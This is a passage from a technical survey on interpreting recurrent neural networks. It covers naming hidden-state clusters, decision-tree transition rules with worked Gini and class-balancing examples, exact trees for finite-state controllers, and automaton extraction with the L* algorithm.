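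The choice of layer makes this worse. Kazhdan and colleagues clustered the recurrent layer closest to the output, where the vectors for different answers tend to be well separated. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the same pattern in a recurrent network that classifies users' sentences by intent, where the final hidden states formed a distinct cluster for each intent. Clustering this close to the output is likely to recover the list of classes.

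A wrong name is also hard to notice. The names come from the list of classes, and the only warning sign is a low majority share. A low share can show that a cluster contains different answers, but not that two clusters named "sick" represent different things.

### Distinguishing two kinds of "sick"

Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that two clusters with the same name, sick_1 and sick_2, may correspond to different courses of illness. A diagram in their paper divides patients into "common cold", "respiratory condition" and "heart condition", but this division illustrates what they expect from finer clustering and isn't a result.

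To support such names, a researcher would first have to show that the two clusters are really different, since k-means always returns the requested number of clusters. The researcher would then compare the patients in each. Suppose low blood pressure and a fast heart rate are common in sick_1 and rare in sick_2. A doctor might propose "failing circulation" for sick_1. But sick_1 might simply contain later hours of the stay, when these signs are more common. The researcher would need to compare patients at the same hour, and then check the name on patients whose data wasn't used to choose it.

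Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, do something similar for image networks. They start with a network that has learned a coarse concept from labels, such as "contains vegetables", and look for finer concepts within it, such as "contains onions", by training a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rebuilds each vector from a few features out of a large set. Experts then name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. Hill and colleagues also created a data set of computer-generated kitchens in which the true contents of every picture are known, but nobody has such complete labels for intensive-care patients.

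For hospital data, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) gives the most detailed names so far. It trains its models on MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that Kazhdan and colleagues used, and its successor, MIMIC-IV. Each concept combines a few clinical variables with the periods in which they matter, so its description covers what happened and when. However, each concept is a feature of a vector rather than a state in a machine.

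*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel et al., 2025) explains why concepts for time series are hard to obtain. Labelling examples by hand takes a lot of work. Computing features directly from the data is easier, but the network may not use those features, especially if it has learned a shortcut. A third method clusters the stretches of input that activate particular units, but in deep networks these stretches can become too long to mean much.

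### Reading the inputs that lead to a state

States are easier to name when the inputs are text, which people can read. In *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, Hou and Zhou (2018) trained small networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative and extracted machines with two states. They listed all the words that moved a machine from one state to the other. In their simplest gated network, the words leading to the accepting state included "wonderful", "spectacular" and "sweetness". In other training runs, the same transition led to the rejecting state, and its words included "dullest" and "confusing".

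The reader chooses the concept that names a state, and exceptions in the word list suggest that the name may be wrong. "Wicked", "jailed" and "corruption" also led to the accepting state, while "merry" and "romancing" led to the rejecting one. Some of these may be reasonable, since a good film can be about corruption. Others may be side effects of the method, which keeps only the most frequent transition for each word. With ordinary k-means, the machines Hou and Zhou extracted matched the network's answers on only 75% of the reviews used to extract them.

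They also trained the network five times from different starting weights. State 1 was the accepting state in two runs and state 0 in the other three. The same state number can have different roles in different runs, so a researcher has to name the states again after every retraining. Each run's list also covered only some of the positive or negative words, so a name based on one list may be too narrow.

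In a two-state machine, the names "positive" and "negative" only repeat the network's two possible answers. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used 40 states and displayed the common words and phrases for each. For a network that detects toxic comments, the words displayed for state 39 included "stupid" and "idiot". The network's running prediction in that state was negative 39,948 times and positive 5,046 times (89% negative), so majority labelling would name it "negative". The words suggest a more informative name, such as "has just read an insult".

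DeepSeer also lists patterns that occur only in misclassified texts. For the toxicity network, these included "...", "!!!" and "???", which suggests the network had learned to rely on punctuation. In a study with 28 programmers, those using DeepSeer identified the causes of mistakes more accurately than those using LIME, a tool that scores the importance of each word in a single prediction. This is good evidence that the word lists are useful, but the study didn't test whether people interpret a particular state correctly.

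One of the paper's examples shows how easily a reader can be misled. The network judged a comment negative after "ugly head", then changed to positive at "quarters". In the training data, 27 positive comments and only one negative comment contained "quarters", and the word led to a state associated with positive predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network may have learned a false link between the word and a positive tone. But about 92% of the training comments were positive, so about 26 of any 28 would be positive by chance, and the count alone is weak evidence of such a link.

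A measure called lift corrects for this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it to rank the words that go with a concept:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

The lift of word w for concept c is the frequency of w in texts with c, divided by its frequency in all texts. A lift of 1 means no association. For "quarters" and positive comments, the lift is only about 1.05.

Language models can now propose names too. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) prompts a language model with the words or word fragments in a cluster, the words that the network predicts next and a few example sentences, and asks for a label of two to six words. This saves a lot of reading, but *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) warns that generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak, so it checks each name against the displayed examples and separately tests whether the network uses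 the concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares the generated names with names that people choose independently from the same evidence. Either paper's approach would work for machine states, at least when the inputs are text.

### Describing a unit with a decision tree

In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) trained an LSTM to predict the next character in Linux source code, with help from a hidden Markov model, a simpler sequence model with a fixed number of states. They then fitted a decision tree that predicts the value of one hidden unit from the preceding characters. If the unit's value depends mainly on whether a comment symbol has just appeared, the tree shows this, and a person can call the unit a "comment" unit.

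The tree describes a single unit. For clusters, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured each character of the code by the cluster of its hidden vector. One colour covered comments, spaces between words and spaces at the start of a line, so its cluster has no obvious short name. Another covered indentation, and opening and closing brackets had different colours.

The same kind of tree could predict whether the network is in a given cluster. The person would still choose the name, but the tree would define it in a way that others could test. If the tree often failed to predict the cluster on new text, the definition would be wrong or incomplete. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez show their tree but don't report its error rate. They also found that most of the network's ten units tracked comment characters, so naming one of them "the comment unit" would wrongly suggest that only that unit tracks them.

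### Decoding the states of a known automaton

When the true automaton is known, its states can serve as names for the network's hidden states. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, tested this on about 500 random regular languages, whose smallest DFAs had up to 14 states. They trained a network on 1,000 strings from each language, then trained a decoder to predict the DFA's state from the network's hidden vector. A linear decoder, which draws flat boundaries between the states, did as well as more flexible ones.

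Decoding accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFAs got larger. Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating some states as one. They tried merging every pair of states, kept the merger that gave the best accuracy, and repeated the process. A few mergers were usually enough for high accuracy.

The merged states often had something in common. In a language of simple email addresses, among the first to merge were two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. "Reading letters" would be a better name for the merged state than either original name. In a language of dates, states for the same position in the string merged.

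Merging always makes decoding easier, and with only one state left the accuracy is 100%. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their mergers with random ones, which did worse. They also checked the transitions. If g is the decoder and δ is the DFA's transition function, the names should satisfy

g(h_t) = δ(g(h_{t-1}), x_t)

after allowing for merged states. A decoder that names individual vectors correctly but breaks this rule hasn't found the automaton's structure.

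These checks make wrong names easier to detect than in any of the methods above. However, a smallest DFA has no redundant states, so a network that didn't distinguish two of them would misclassify some strings. The networks that appeared to merge states had therefore either learned their languages imperfectly or encoded the distinction in a form that the decoders missed. Merging is not inevitable, since flat boundaries separated the true states in most of Muškardin and colleagues' networks.

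### Concept directions from labelled examples

A researcher without an automaton can still supply examples of a concept. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, studied a recurrent network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, also from MIMIC-III. They collected the network's internal vectors for patients with a concept and for a control group without it, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two. The direction from the control group towards the concept group is called a concept activation vector. If a patient's vectors move in that direction over time, the concept is becoming more present.

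Clinicians helped define the concepts as rules about recorded events. The "antibiotics" concept, for example, used 18 drugs as a stand-in for bacterial infection. Diagnoses would be more direct, but hospitals typically record them at the end of a stay, so they don't show when a condition began. Mincu and colleagues matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay and other characteristics, so that the direction wouldn't simply capture a difference in one of these.

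To test each concept, Mincu and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and retrained the classifier. A real concept should do clearly better than the shuffled ones. "Antibiotics" passed, although the classifier was right only 61% to 65% of the time. "Sex" failed, with a balanced accuracy between 0.47 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. They caution that this doesn't prove the network doesn't use sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong.

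A direction can pass the test because of an unmatched difference between the groups, and a researcher can keep adjusting the examples until the desired concept appears. A direction may also be present without affecting the prediction, so Mincu and colleagues separately measured how much the output would change with a small step along it. This measure can be unstable. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes an image network in which the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

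Kazhdan and colleagues mention concept directions as a possible extension of their method. If the vectors in sick_1 pointed towards "infection" much more than those in sick_2, that would be a reason to name the two clusters differently. This would work only for concepts that a clinician had defined, and a cluster that matched none of them should stay unnamed.

### Recurring population patterns

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, treat a concept as a pattern of activity that returns whenever the concept occurs. For a known concept, such as the word "cheese", they average the network's vectors over all its occurrences and keep the units whose values stay close to the average. A new vector h counts as an instance of the concept if

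‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where C is the set of units they kept, m_C is their average activity, d is the number of units in the layer and Δ is a tolerance. This defines a region around an average, much like a k-means cluster, but it ignores the units that vary from one occurrence to the next.

Here the concept comes from labels in the text. A wrong name would cause missed occurrences or false alarms on new text, and Wu and colleagues measure both. They also insert a pattern into the network and check whether the output changes as it should if the name is right. However, if a network represents the same word differently in different contexts, the average may fit none of those representations well. Wu and colleagues found signs of such patterns in small recurrent networks trained on sequences where "CD" had a different continuation in "ABCD" than in "CDAB".

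Wu and colleagues also have a version that needs no labels. It searches a layer of the language model Llama 3 for up to 2,000 recurring patterns, which then need names, as clusters do. They compare these patterns with parts of speech, such as nouns and adjectives, so they can only confirm concepts that grammarians have already named.

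## Decision trees as transition rules

Once the clusters have names, the machine needs a rule for moving between them. For a formal language, a table with one row for each pair of state and symbol is enough. A machine with five states that reads 0s and 1s needs ten rows.

Sensor readings don't fit into a table like this. A light reading of 412.3 lux may occur only once in the training data, and most new readings will match no row exactly. Rounding the readings to a few levels works only when there are few features. With ten levels each, the four features in the room-occupancy data have 10,000 combinations, and the table needs that many rows for every state. The hospital data has 17 clinical variables. Even with three levels each, these have about 129 million combinations (3^17), and the patients in the data would fill only a tiny fraction of the rows.

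A decision tree shortens the table by grouping rows. The test "is the light below 300 lux?" covers every combination of temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. The tree also gives an answer for inputs that never occurred in the data, though that answer may be wrong.

Grouping inputs helps even when the transition table is finite and complete. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) work with state machines that choose actions. They note that a single arrow in such a machine may stand for an enormous number of inputs. A table lists all these inputs but doesn't show what they have in common, which is the reason for using decision trees instead.

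### Building the training set

Kazhdan and colleagues get the data for their trees from the network's training sequences. For each sequence, they record the hidden vector after every step and replace it with the concept of its cluster. Each step then gives a triple of the previous concept, the new input and the next concept. In this invented sequence, light is the only input.

| Step | Previous concept | Light (lux) | Next concept |
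|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 40 | empty |
| 2 | empty | 430 | occupied |
| 3 | occupied | 450 | occupied |
| 4 | occupied | 440 | occupied |
| 5 | occupied | 90 | empty |
| 6 | empty | 60 | empty |

They then prepare a separate training set for each concept:

1. Group the triples by previous concept. Steps 3, 4 and 5 go into the set for "occupied", and the others go into the set for "empty".
2. Drop the previous concept, which is now the same throughout the set. This leaves pairs such as (450, occupied) and (90, empty).
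3. Balance the set by discarding examples until every next concept appears equally often. The set for "occupied" has two stays and one departure, so it loses one of the stays.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the next concept from the input.

In symbols, the set for concept c before balancing is

D_c = {(x_t, c_t) : c_{t-1} = c}

Balancing is necessary because stays usually far outnumber departures. If someone works in the office for eight hours, a sensor that records once a minute gives 479 stays and one departure. A tree that never predicts a departure is right on 99.8% of these examples, but a machine with that tree would never leave "occupied".

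The next concepts come from the network's hidden vectors, not from a record of who was in the room. If the network wrongly moves to "empty" whenever a cloud covers the sun, a good tree will make the same mistake.

However, the trees and the network don't always have the same inputs. The hospital network also received 17 yes-or-no features showing whether each clinical value was measured or estimated to fill a gap. Kazhdan and colleagues left these out of the surrogate, which made it easier to read and slightly improved its performance. But whether a value was measured can be informative, since a doctor may order a blood test because a patient looks worse. If the network relies on such clues, their effect can only appear in the trees as the effect of other variables.

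### Choosing a split

The fitting algorithm chooses a tree's tests one at a time. Kazhdan and colleagues used the software library scikit-learn, which by default scores each possible test by Gini impurity. For a group of examples in which a share p_i has label i,

Gini = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

This is the probability that two examples drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels are the same and 0.5 when the group is split evenly between two labels.

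Suppose the balanced set for "occupied" contains these eight invented examples:

| Light (lux) | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Next concept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480 | empty |
| 60 | 650 | empty |
| 110 | 900 | occupied |
| 150 | 520 | empty |
| 180 | 610 | empty |
| 420 | 560 | occupied |
| 480 | 500 | occupied |
| 510 | 820 | occupied |

There are four departures and four stays, so the impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. The test "is the light below 300 lux?" puts all four departures and one stay on one side, and the remaining three stays on the other.

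- Below 300 lux, the impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32.
- Above 300 lux, all the labels are the same, so the impurity is 0.

The average, weighted by group size, is (5/8) × 0.32 + (3/8) × 0 = 0.2. The algorithm calculates this average for every useful threshold on every feature and keeps the test with the lowest one. A light threshold of 165 lux would give 0.375, and the best threshold for carbon dioxide would give 0.33, so 300 lux becomes the first test.

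The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. The bright group needs no more tests. In the dim group, the one stay has a carbon dioxide level of 900 parts per million and the departures are all at 650 or below, so a threshold of 775 separates them. The finished tree has a depth of two and predicts "occupied" if the light is above 300 lux or the carbon dioxide is above 775 parts per million, and "empty" otherwise.

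One example isn't enough to tell whether the second test reflects a real pattern, such as people working by the light of a screen, or only fits one odd reading. Each deeper test in a tree is chosen using fewer examples, so deep trees tend to fit chance patterns in the data.

### Reading the published trees

Kazhdan and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of two for room occupancy and three for hospital mortality. These limits gave the best results and kept the trees readable. A tree of depth two has at most three tests, so the room-occupancy machine, with two states, has at most six in total. A tree of depth three has at most seven tests, so the hospital machine, with three states, has at most 21.

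A depth limit guarantees a short tree whether or not the network's behaviour is simple. (Tree regularisation works from the other side, by training the network so that a small tree can imitate it.)

The published tree for "occupied" depends mainly on light. Kazhdan and colleagues explain this by people switching on the lights when they come in, but this tree governs departures, so the relevant habit is switching the lights off. In an office where the last person often leaves the lights on, the tree could keep the machine in "occupied" all night. The next step would be to check whether the network makes the same mistake.

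The tree for "healthy" can predict only "healthy" or "uncertain", because the network never moved directly from "healthy" to "sick" in the tree's training data. In the extracted machine, a patient can therefore go from "healthy" to "sick" only through "uncertain". This may reflect how the network changes its predictions, or it may result from the data including only patients for whom the network's output was confident. If a sudden collapse took the network from "healthy" to "sick" in one step, the machine would reach "sick" at least one step late.

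A tree uses the tests that best predict the network's moves, which may not involve the inputs the network relies on. If two features rise and fall together, the tree may use either one. As a partial check, Kazhdan and colleagues also trained small neural networks as transition rules and compared them with the trees for the "uncertain" state. To measure a feature's importance to the small network, they shuffled the feature's values among the examples and recorded how much the predictions got worse.

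The tree's four most important features were all among the neural network's top five. The remaining feature, the network's second most important, was the share of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that the network could use this variable in ways too complex for a tree. The overlap shows that the choice of features doesn't depend entirely on the type of rule. It is weaker evidence about which features the original recurrent network uses, since both rules were fitted to the same triples.

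The neural-network rules imitated the hospital network more closely than the trees did, but people can't read them directly. To explain a single step, Kazhdan and colleagues had to use LIME, the tool that scores the importance of each input. With a tree, the path from the first test to the prediction already explains the step.

### Adding earlier inputs

The machine doesn't record how the hidden vector moves inside a cluster. Kazhdan and colleagues try to recover some of this lost history with a context window, which gives the tree the previous w inputs as well as the current one. If each input has n features, the tree can split on n(w + 1) columns. With w = 5, the four room features become 24 columns and the 17 clinical variables become 102.

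The averaging network from the first section shows how long the window may need to be. The inputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0 both left it in "low", but a further input of 1 moved it to "high" only after the first sequence. The two sequences differ only in their first input, so the window must cover all three inputs before the final 1 to distinguish them.

Kazhdan and colleagues measured the effect of the window with the F1 score. The score combines the share of the surrogate's positive outputs that match the network's with the share of the network's positive outputs that the surrogate reproduces. On room occupancy, larger windows lowered the score by about 1–2% for both trees and neural-network rules. On hospital mortality, larger windows did not significantly change the trees' score but raised the neural-network rules' score by about 2%.

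For room occupancy, Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that the current reading is enough and that the extra columns only add noise. Their pseudocode could also lower accuracy slightly in sequences of 60 readings, because a machine with a window of w stays in its starting concept until w earlier inputs are available.

For the hospital data, they suggest that trees couldn't extract the information in the earlier inputs. This is plausible, because each test in a tree compares one column with a fixed threshold. Checking whether the heart rate has risen by 20 since the last reading requires comparing two columns. A tree can only approximate this with a series of tests, such as "below 80 before" and "above 100 now", and a tree of depth three can apply at most three tests to each input. Adding the change in heart rate as a column would let the tree test it in one step.

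The main experiments used no window at all, so the published trees read only the current input.

### The cost of balancing

Balancing makes the tree take departures seriously, but it also teaches the tree that they are as common as stays. Suppose that the network leaves a state in 2% of steps, and that a tree trained on balanced data is right 95% of the time on departures and 95% of the time on stays. Over 10,000 steps, the results would be:

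| | Tree predicts a departure | Tree predicts a stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network leaves | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Network stays | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The tree predicts 680 departures, and 490 of them (72%) are false. Its accuracy over all steps is still 95%, so that figure alone would hide the problem.

The same effect appears in each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree. If a share q of a leaf's balanced examples are departures, the real probability of a departure there is

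p = 0.02q / (0.02q + 0.98(1 − q))

For q = 0.95, p is only 0.28. A departure is more likely than a stay only when q is above 0.98, but a tree trained on balanced data predicts a departure whenever q is above 0.5.

A false departure does more harm in a state machine than in an ordinary classifier, because the machine then uses the wrong tree for its next step. If the room is brightly lit, the tree for "empty" will probably send the machine back to "occupied" a minute later. A machine monitoring a patient whose readings change slowly could stay in the wrong state for much longer.

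One remedy is to fit the tree on balanced data and then correct each leaf with the formula above. The machine would make fewer false departures but miss more real ones, so the right threshold depends on which error matters more. Balancing also keeps only 200 of the 9,800 stays in the example, and may discard most of the rare cases in which someone stays in a dim room. Giving each stay a smaller weight would keep all of them, though the leaves would still need the correction.

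Kazhdan and colleagues say the size and balance of these training sets are hard to predict or control, and balancing the sets solves only part of the problem. As future work, they suggest querying the network to generate the most informative examples. This could add examples in which the network leaves a state, instead of discarding examples in which it stays.

Before training the network, Kazhdan and colleagues also balanced the hospital data by selecting equal numbers of patients who died and who survived. The machine's rate of entering "sick" on that data is therefore a poor guide to its rate on a real ward.

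### Exact trees for finite-state controllers

Azeem and colleagues build trees that make no errors. They start with a finite-state controller, a state machine that chooses actions from its current state and the latest observation. Researchers use such controllers for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), problems in which a robot or other agent can observe only part of its situation. Planning software can compute a controller directly, or researchers can extract one from a recurrent network.

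Each state of the controller has an action table, which gives an action for each observation, and a transition table, which gives the next state. In many controllers, the transition depends on the observations both before and after the action. The transition table then needs a row for each pair of observations, so it grows much faster than the action table.

Azeem and colleagues convert each table into a tree. Their algorithm treats the rows as training examples and chooses tests that reduce entropy, which, like Gini impurity, measures how mixed the labels are. It keeps splitting until all the rows in each leaf have the same label. Because the table already contains every case, this doesn't risk fitting accidents in the data, as it would in ordinary machine learning.

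This method can't make the trees for the hospital network exact. The hospital data may contain two steps with the same previous concept and input but different next concepts, because the hidden vectors were in different parts of the cluster. No tree that uses only the concept and the input can reproduce both.

#### A mouse in a maze

In one example, a mouse starts at a random place in a maze and has to reach the cheese without entering a trap. It can detect only the walls around its cell, so cells with the same walls look identical. Azeem and colleagues mark these groups of cells with colours. Each observation has seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the mouse can go left and whether it has reached the goal.

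The controller has two states:

- In the first state, the mouse goes up from a blue cell and left from a yellow or cyan one. When it reaches a green or white cell, the controller moves to the second state.
- In the second state, the mouse goes right from a green or yellow cell until it reaches a white one. From white and blue cells, it goes down until it finds the cheese.

One possible route goes up from blue to cyan, left through yellow to white, and then down through blue to the cheese. The mouse moves up from the first blue cell and down from the last, although the two look the same, because the controller's state records whether the mouse has passed a green or white cell.

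None of the trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so this feature does not affect the controller's behaviour. This is hard to see in the tables.

#### How much smaller the trees are

Azeem and colleagues compared the number of rows in the tables with the number of nodes (tests and leaves) in the trees. On 11 controllers for problems where the agent must be certain to reach its goal, the transition trees were 13.5 times smaller on average and the action trees 1.7 times smaller. On 29 controllers for other goals, the averages were 5.54 and 1.66. Individual results varied widely:

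| Controller | States | Transition rows | Transition tree nodes | Action rows | Action tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel (6 × 6 grid) | 5 | 555 | 45 | 50 | 39 |
| Evade (7 × 7 grid) | 30 | 477,329 | 9,226 | 1,085 | 758 |
| Rocks (4 × 4 grid) | 52 | 22,634 | 3,578 | 627 | 740 |
| Network-prio | 1 | 4,912 | 1 | 4,896 | 429 |

Three controllers with only one state, such as network-prio, raise the average reduction for transitions in the second group. Every row of their transition tables leads to the same state, so a single leaf can replace each table. Without these controllers, the average falls to about 3.8. Some action trees were larger than their tables, as in the rocks problem. The evade trees are more than 50 times smaller than the transition tables, but at 9,226 nodes they are still too large for a person to read.

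Azeem and colleagues found a way to shrink the trees further for controllers computed backwards from the goal. In such a controller, state 9 may need to jump to any of the states 0 to 8, so its tree has to distinguish all nine. They replace each long jump with a chain of short ones, in which the controller moves down one state at a time, without acting, until it reaches the right one. With ten states, the total number of destinations to distinguish falls from 45 to 18. This raised the average reduction for transitions in the first group from 13.5 to 16.37, and the controller still takes the same actions.

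#### From readable rules to an explanation

Azeem and colleagues use tree size as a stand-in for readability, but they also asked whether a person can understand the controller by reading the trees. In the refuel problem, a rover must cross a slippery grid without running out of fuel. They could read simple rules from the trees. The rover first goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall, and it refuels whenever it can.

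These rules describe the behaviour completely but don't explain it. Azeem and colleagues had to work out by hand that the rover keeps circling back to its starting corner to refuel until it happens to reach a second fuel station, at row 3 and column 3. The ground is slippery, so a step sometimes carries the rover two cells. If this happens on both its first step south and its first step east, it lands on the station. The controller then moves to its next state, which sends the rover to the southern edge and then east to the target.

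They found the same in each of their case studies. The trees made an explanation possible, while the tables were too large and unstructured to give one, but a person still had to put the explanation together. This is difficult because, although each rule is clear on its own, its purpose depends on what the rover does over many steps. The hospital machine probably has the same problem, and a reader who understands all three trees may still not see what typically happens to a patient over 48 hours.

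This evidence is informal, since the people who judged the explanations had also designed the method. A case study on heart disease shows another limit. The controller's first tree sensibly starts with an electrocardiogram and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. But the planning software hadn't fully explored some later situations, so the controller chooses between treatments at random there. The trees reproduce these random choices exactly, and Azeem and colleagues conclude that a human expert would have to step in.

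The trees represent the same controller in another form, so they are not surrogates for it. If the controller were extracted from a recurrent network, it would be a surrogate for that network. Any disagreement with the network would come from the extraction, because rewriting the tables as trees would not change the controller's behavior.

### Converting a whole network into one tree

Some neural networks can also be converted exactly into decision trees, without any clusters or concepts. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called RENTT for networks with piecewise linear units. The most common example is the ReLU unit, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A tree can find the pattern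 by testing the units one by one, and each leaf gives the weighted sum for that pattern.

A recurrent network uses its units again at every step, so the tree needs one level for each unit at each step. Take an invented network with one unit, which starts at h_0 = 0 and updates by

h_t = max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)

For a sequence of two inputs, the tree first tests whether x_1 is positive.

- If it is, h_1 = x_1, and the next test is whether x_1 + x_2 is positive. If so, h_2 = x_1 + x_2, and otherwise h_2 = 0.
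- If it isn't, h_1 = 0, and the next test is whether x_2 is positive. If so, h_2 = x_2, and otherwise h_2 = 0.

This tree is exact, but it works only for sequences of two inputs. A third input would add another level, whereas a state machine uses the same rules at every step. The tests also get harder to read, because each may combine every feature from every earlier step. A ReLU network with 150 units that reads 60 steps would need 9,000 levels, and a complete tree of that depth has 2^9000 leaves.

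RENTT avoids building most of this tree by including only the paths that the data follows. The smaller tree matches the network on that data, but a new input may follow a path that is missing, and adding that path requires the original network. Monke and colleagues have implemented the method for fully connected networks, which have no recurrent memory, but give only the mathematics for recurrent ones.

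RENTT's exact method doesn't apply to the room-occupancy LSTM. The LSTM's units follow smooth curves, which RENTT can only approximate with straight pieces, and using more pieces makes the tree much larger. An LSTM also multiplies its gates by its memory, and the product of two changing quantities isn't a straight-line function even when each of them is.

Monke and colleagues accept that the resulting trees are too complex to read, and use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output. In every comparison they made for individual predictions, LIME's scores differed from these exact contributions by more than 150% on average. Part of this gap arises because the methods measure from different baselines, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about using LIME to explain neural-network transition rules. RENTT might explain them better, since the rules that Kazhdan and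 colleagues trained were fully connected ReLU networks with 250 hidden units.

A RENTT tree is built from a trained network and, where the conversion is exact, has perfect fidelity on the data. It is better described as an equivalent form of the network than as a surrogate, because a surrogate should be readable and simpler than its network, and the tree is neither.

### Trees with their own memory

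In *Decision Trees That Remember*, Marton and Schneider (2025) build the memory into the tree itself. Their ReMeDe trees carry a few numbers from step to step, as a recurrent network does. Each split can test either an input feature or one of these numbers, and each leaf determines both the output and any change to the memory.

One of their tasks is to remember whether the first number in a sequence was positive or negative. The next few inputs are close to zero, and when a trigger value of 1 arrives, the tree must output 1 or −1 to match the first number. A small tree can do this with one number as its memory, which starts at 0:

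- If the input isn't the trigger and the memory is 0, store the sign of the input.
- If the input isn't the trigger and the memory isn't 0, leave the memory alone.
- If the input is the trigger, output −1 if the memory is negative and 1 otherwise.

A context window could solve this task only if it reached back to the first input. The memory works for any delay.

Marton and Schneider also show a tree that learned a version of this rule from data. It updates the memory only while the stored number is between −0.23 and 0.13. The update multiplies the input by 37.63 and then applies the tanh function, which maps the result to between −1 and 1. A first input of 0.1 therefore sets the memory to almost 1, outside the interval, and later inputs can't change it. A first input of 0.002 sets it to only about 0.08, so the next input can still overwrite it. A reader can tell from the two thresholds and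 the multiplier that the learned rule is close to the ideal one but not identical to it.

Like neural networks, the trees are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps to reduce its errors. On five artificial tasks, both the trees and LSTMs reached perfect accuracy, and the trees had 26 nodes on average. This is only a proof of concept, because the delays in four of the tasks were between three and seven steps, and Marton and Schneider didn't test the trees on real data.

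The hospital machine is similar in form to a ReMeDe tree. Adding a first test on the previous concept would combine the machine's three trees into one, with that concept serving as the memory. This memory has only three possible values, each with a name, while a ReMeDe tree stores numbers that a reader has to interpret.

A ReMeDe tree learns its task from correct answers, so it could replace a recurrent network but doesn't explain one. Training it on a network's outputs instead would make it a surrogate for that network, and it could then learn what to remember without first clustering the network's hidden vectors.

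## Learning an automaton by querying the network

A researcher can also extract a state machine without clustering first. An algorithm chooses a string, runs the network on it, records whether the network accepts it, and uses the result to choose the next string. The algorithm infers the states from these results, so the researcher doesn't have to set the number of states in advance.

The standard algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it isn't, L* must receive a counterexample, which here is a string that the DFA and the network classify differently. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained recurrent network to answer both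 kinds of query. They knew of no earlier attempt to do so.

### L* on a tiny language

L* puts two strings in the same state if no suffix added to both would make one accepted and the other rejected. In the language of strings with an even number of 1s, 0 and 11 share a state because both have an even number, so adding the same suffix leaves both in the language or both out of it. A language is regular exactly when this rule sorts strings into finitely many groups, and each group is then one state of the smallest DFA. Marzouk explains this result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

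L* can't try every continuation, so it keeps an observation table with a few prefixes as rows and a few suffixes as columns. An entry is 1 if the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has learned the even-1s language perfectly:

1. The table starts with the empty string as its only row and only column. The empty string has zero 1s, so the entry is 1.
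2. L* extends the row by each symbol. The string 0 gives 1, the same as the empty string. The string 1 gives 0, which matches no existing row, so the table is not "closed". L* closes it by adding 1 as a row.
3. L* extends the new row. The string 10 gives 0, which matches the row for 1, and 11 gives 1, which matches the row for the empty string. The table is now closed.
4. Each distinct row becomes a state. The proposed DFA has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing.

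This took five membership queries, and the DFA is correct, so L* stops at its first proposal.

Now suppose the network has learned the wrong rule and rejects only strings with exactly one 1. It still gives the right answer on all five strings above, so L* proposes the same two-state DFA. The string 111 is a counterexample, since the DFA rejects it and the network accepts it. L* cuts the counterexample into a prefix, 11, and a suffix, 1, and adds them to the table as a row and a column:

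| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | no 1s |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | one 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | two or more 1s |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no 1s |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | one 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | two or more 1s |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | two or more 1s |

The new column separates 11 from the empty string, which previously looked the same. The next proposed automaton has three states and matches the network exactly, including its mistake, after a total of eleven membership queries.

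L* always proposes the smallest DFA consistent with the answers so far. If the language is regular, L* finishes with the smallest correct DFA in time polynomial in the number of states, the alphabet size and the length of the longest counterexample (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*). If the network has learned to count, there may be no correct DFA, and L* can keep adding states until someone stops it.

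### Comparing two automata

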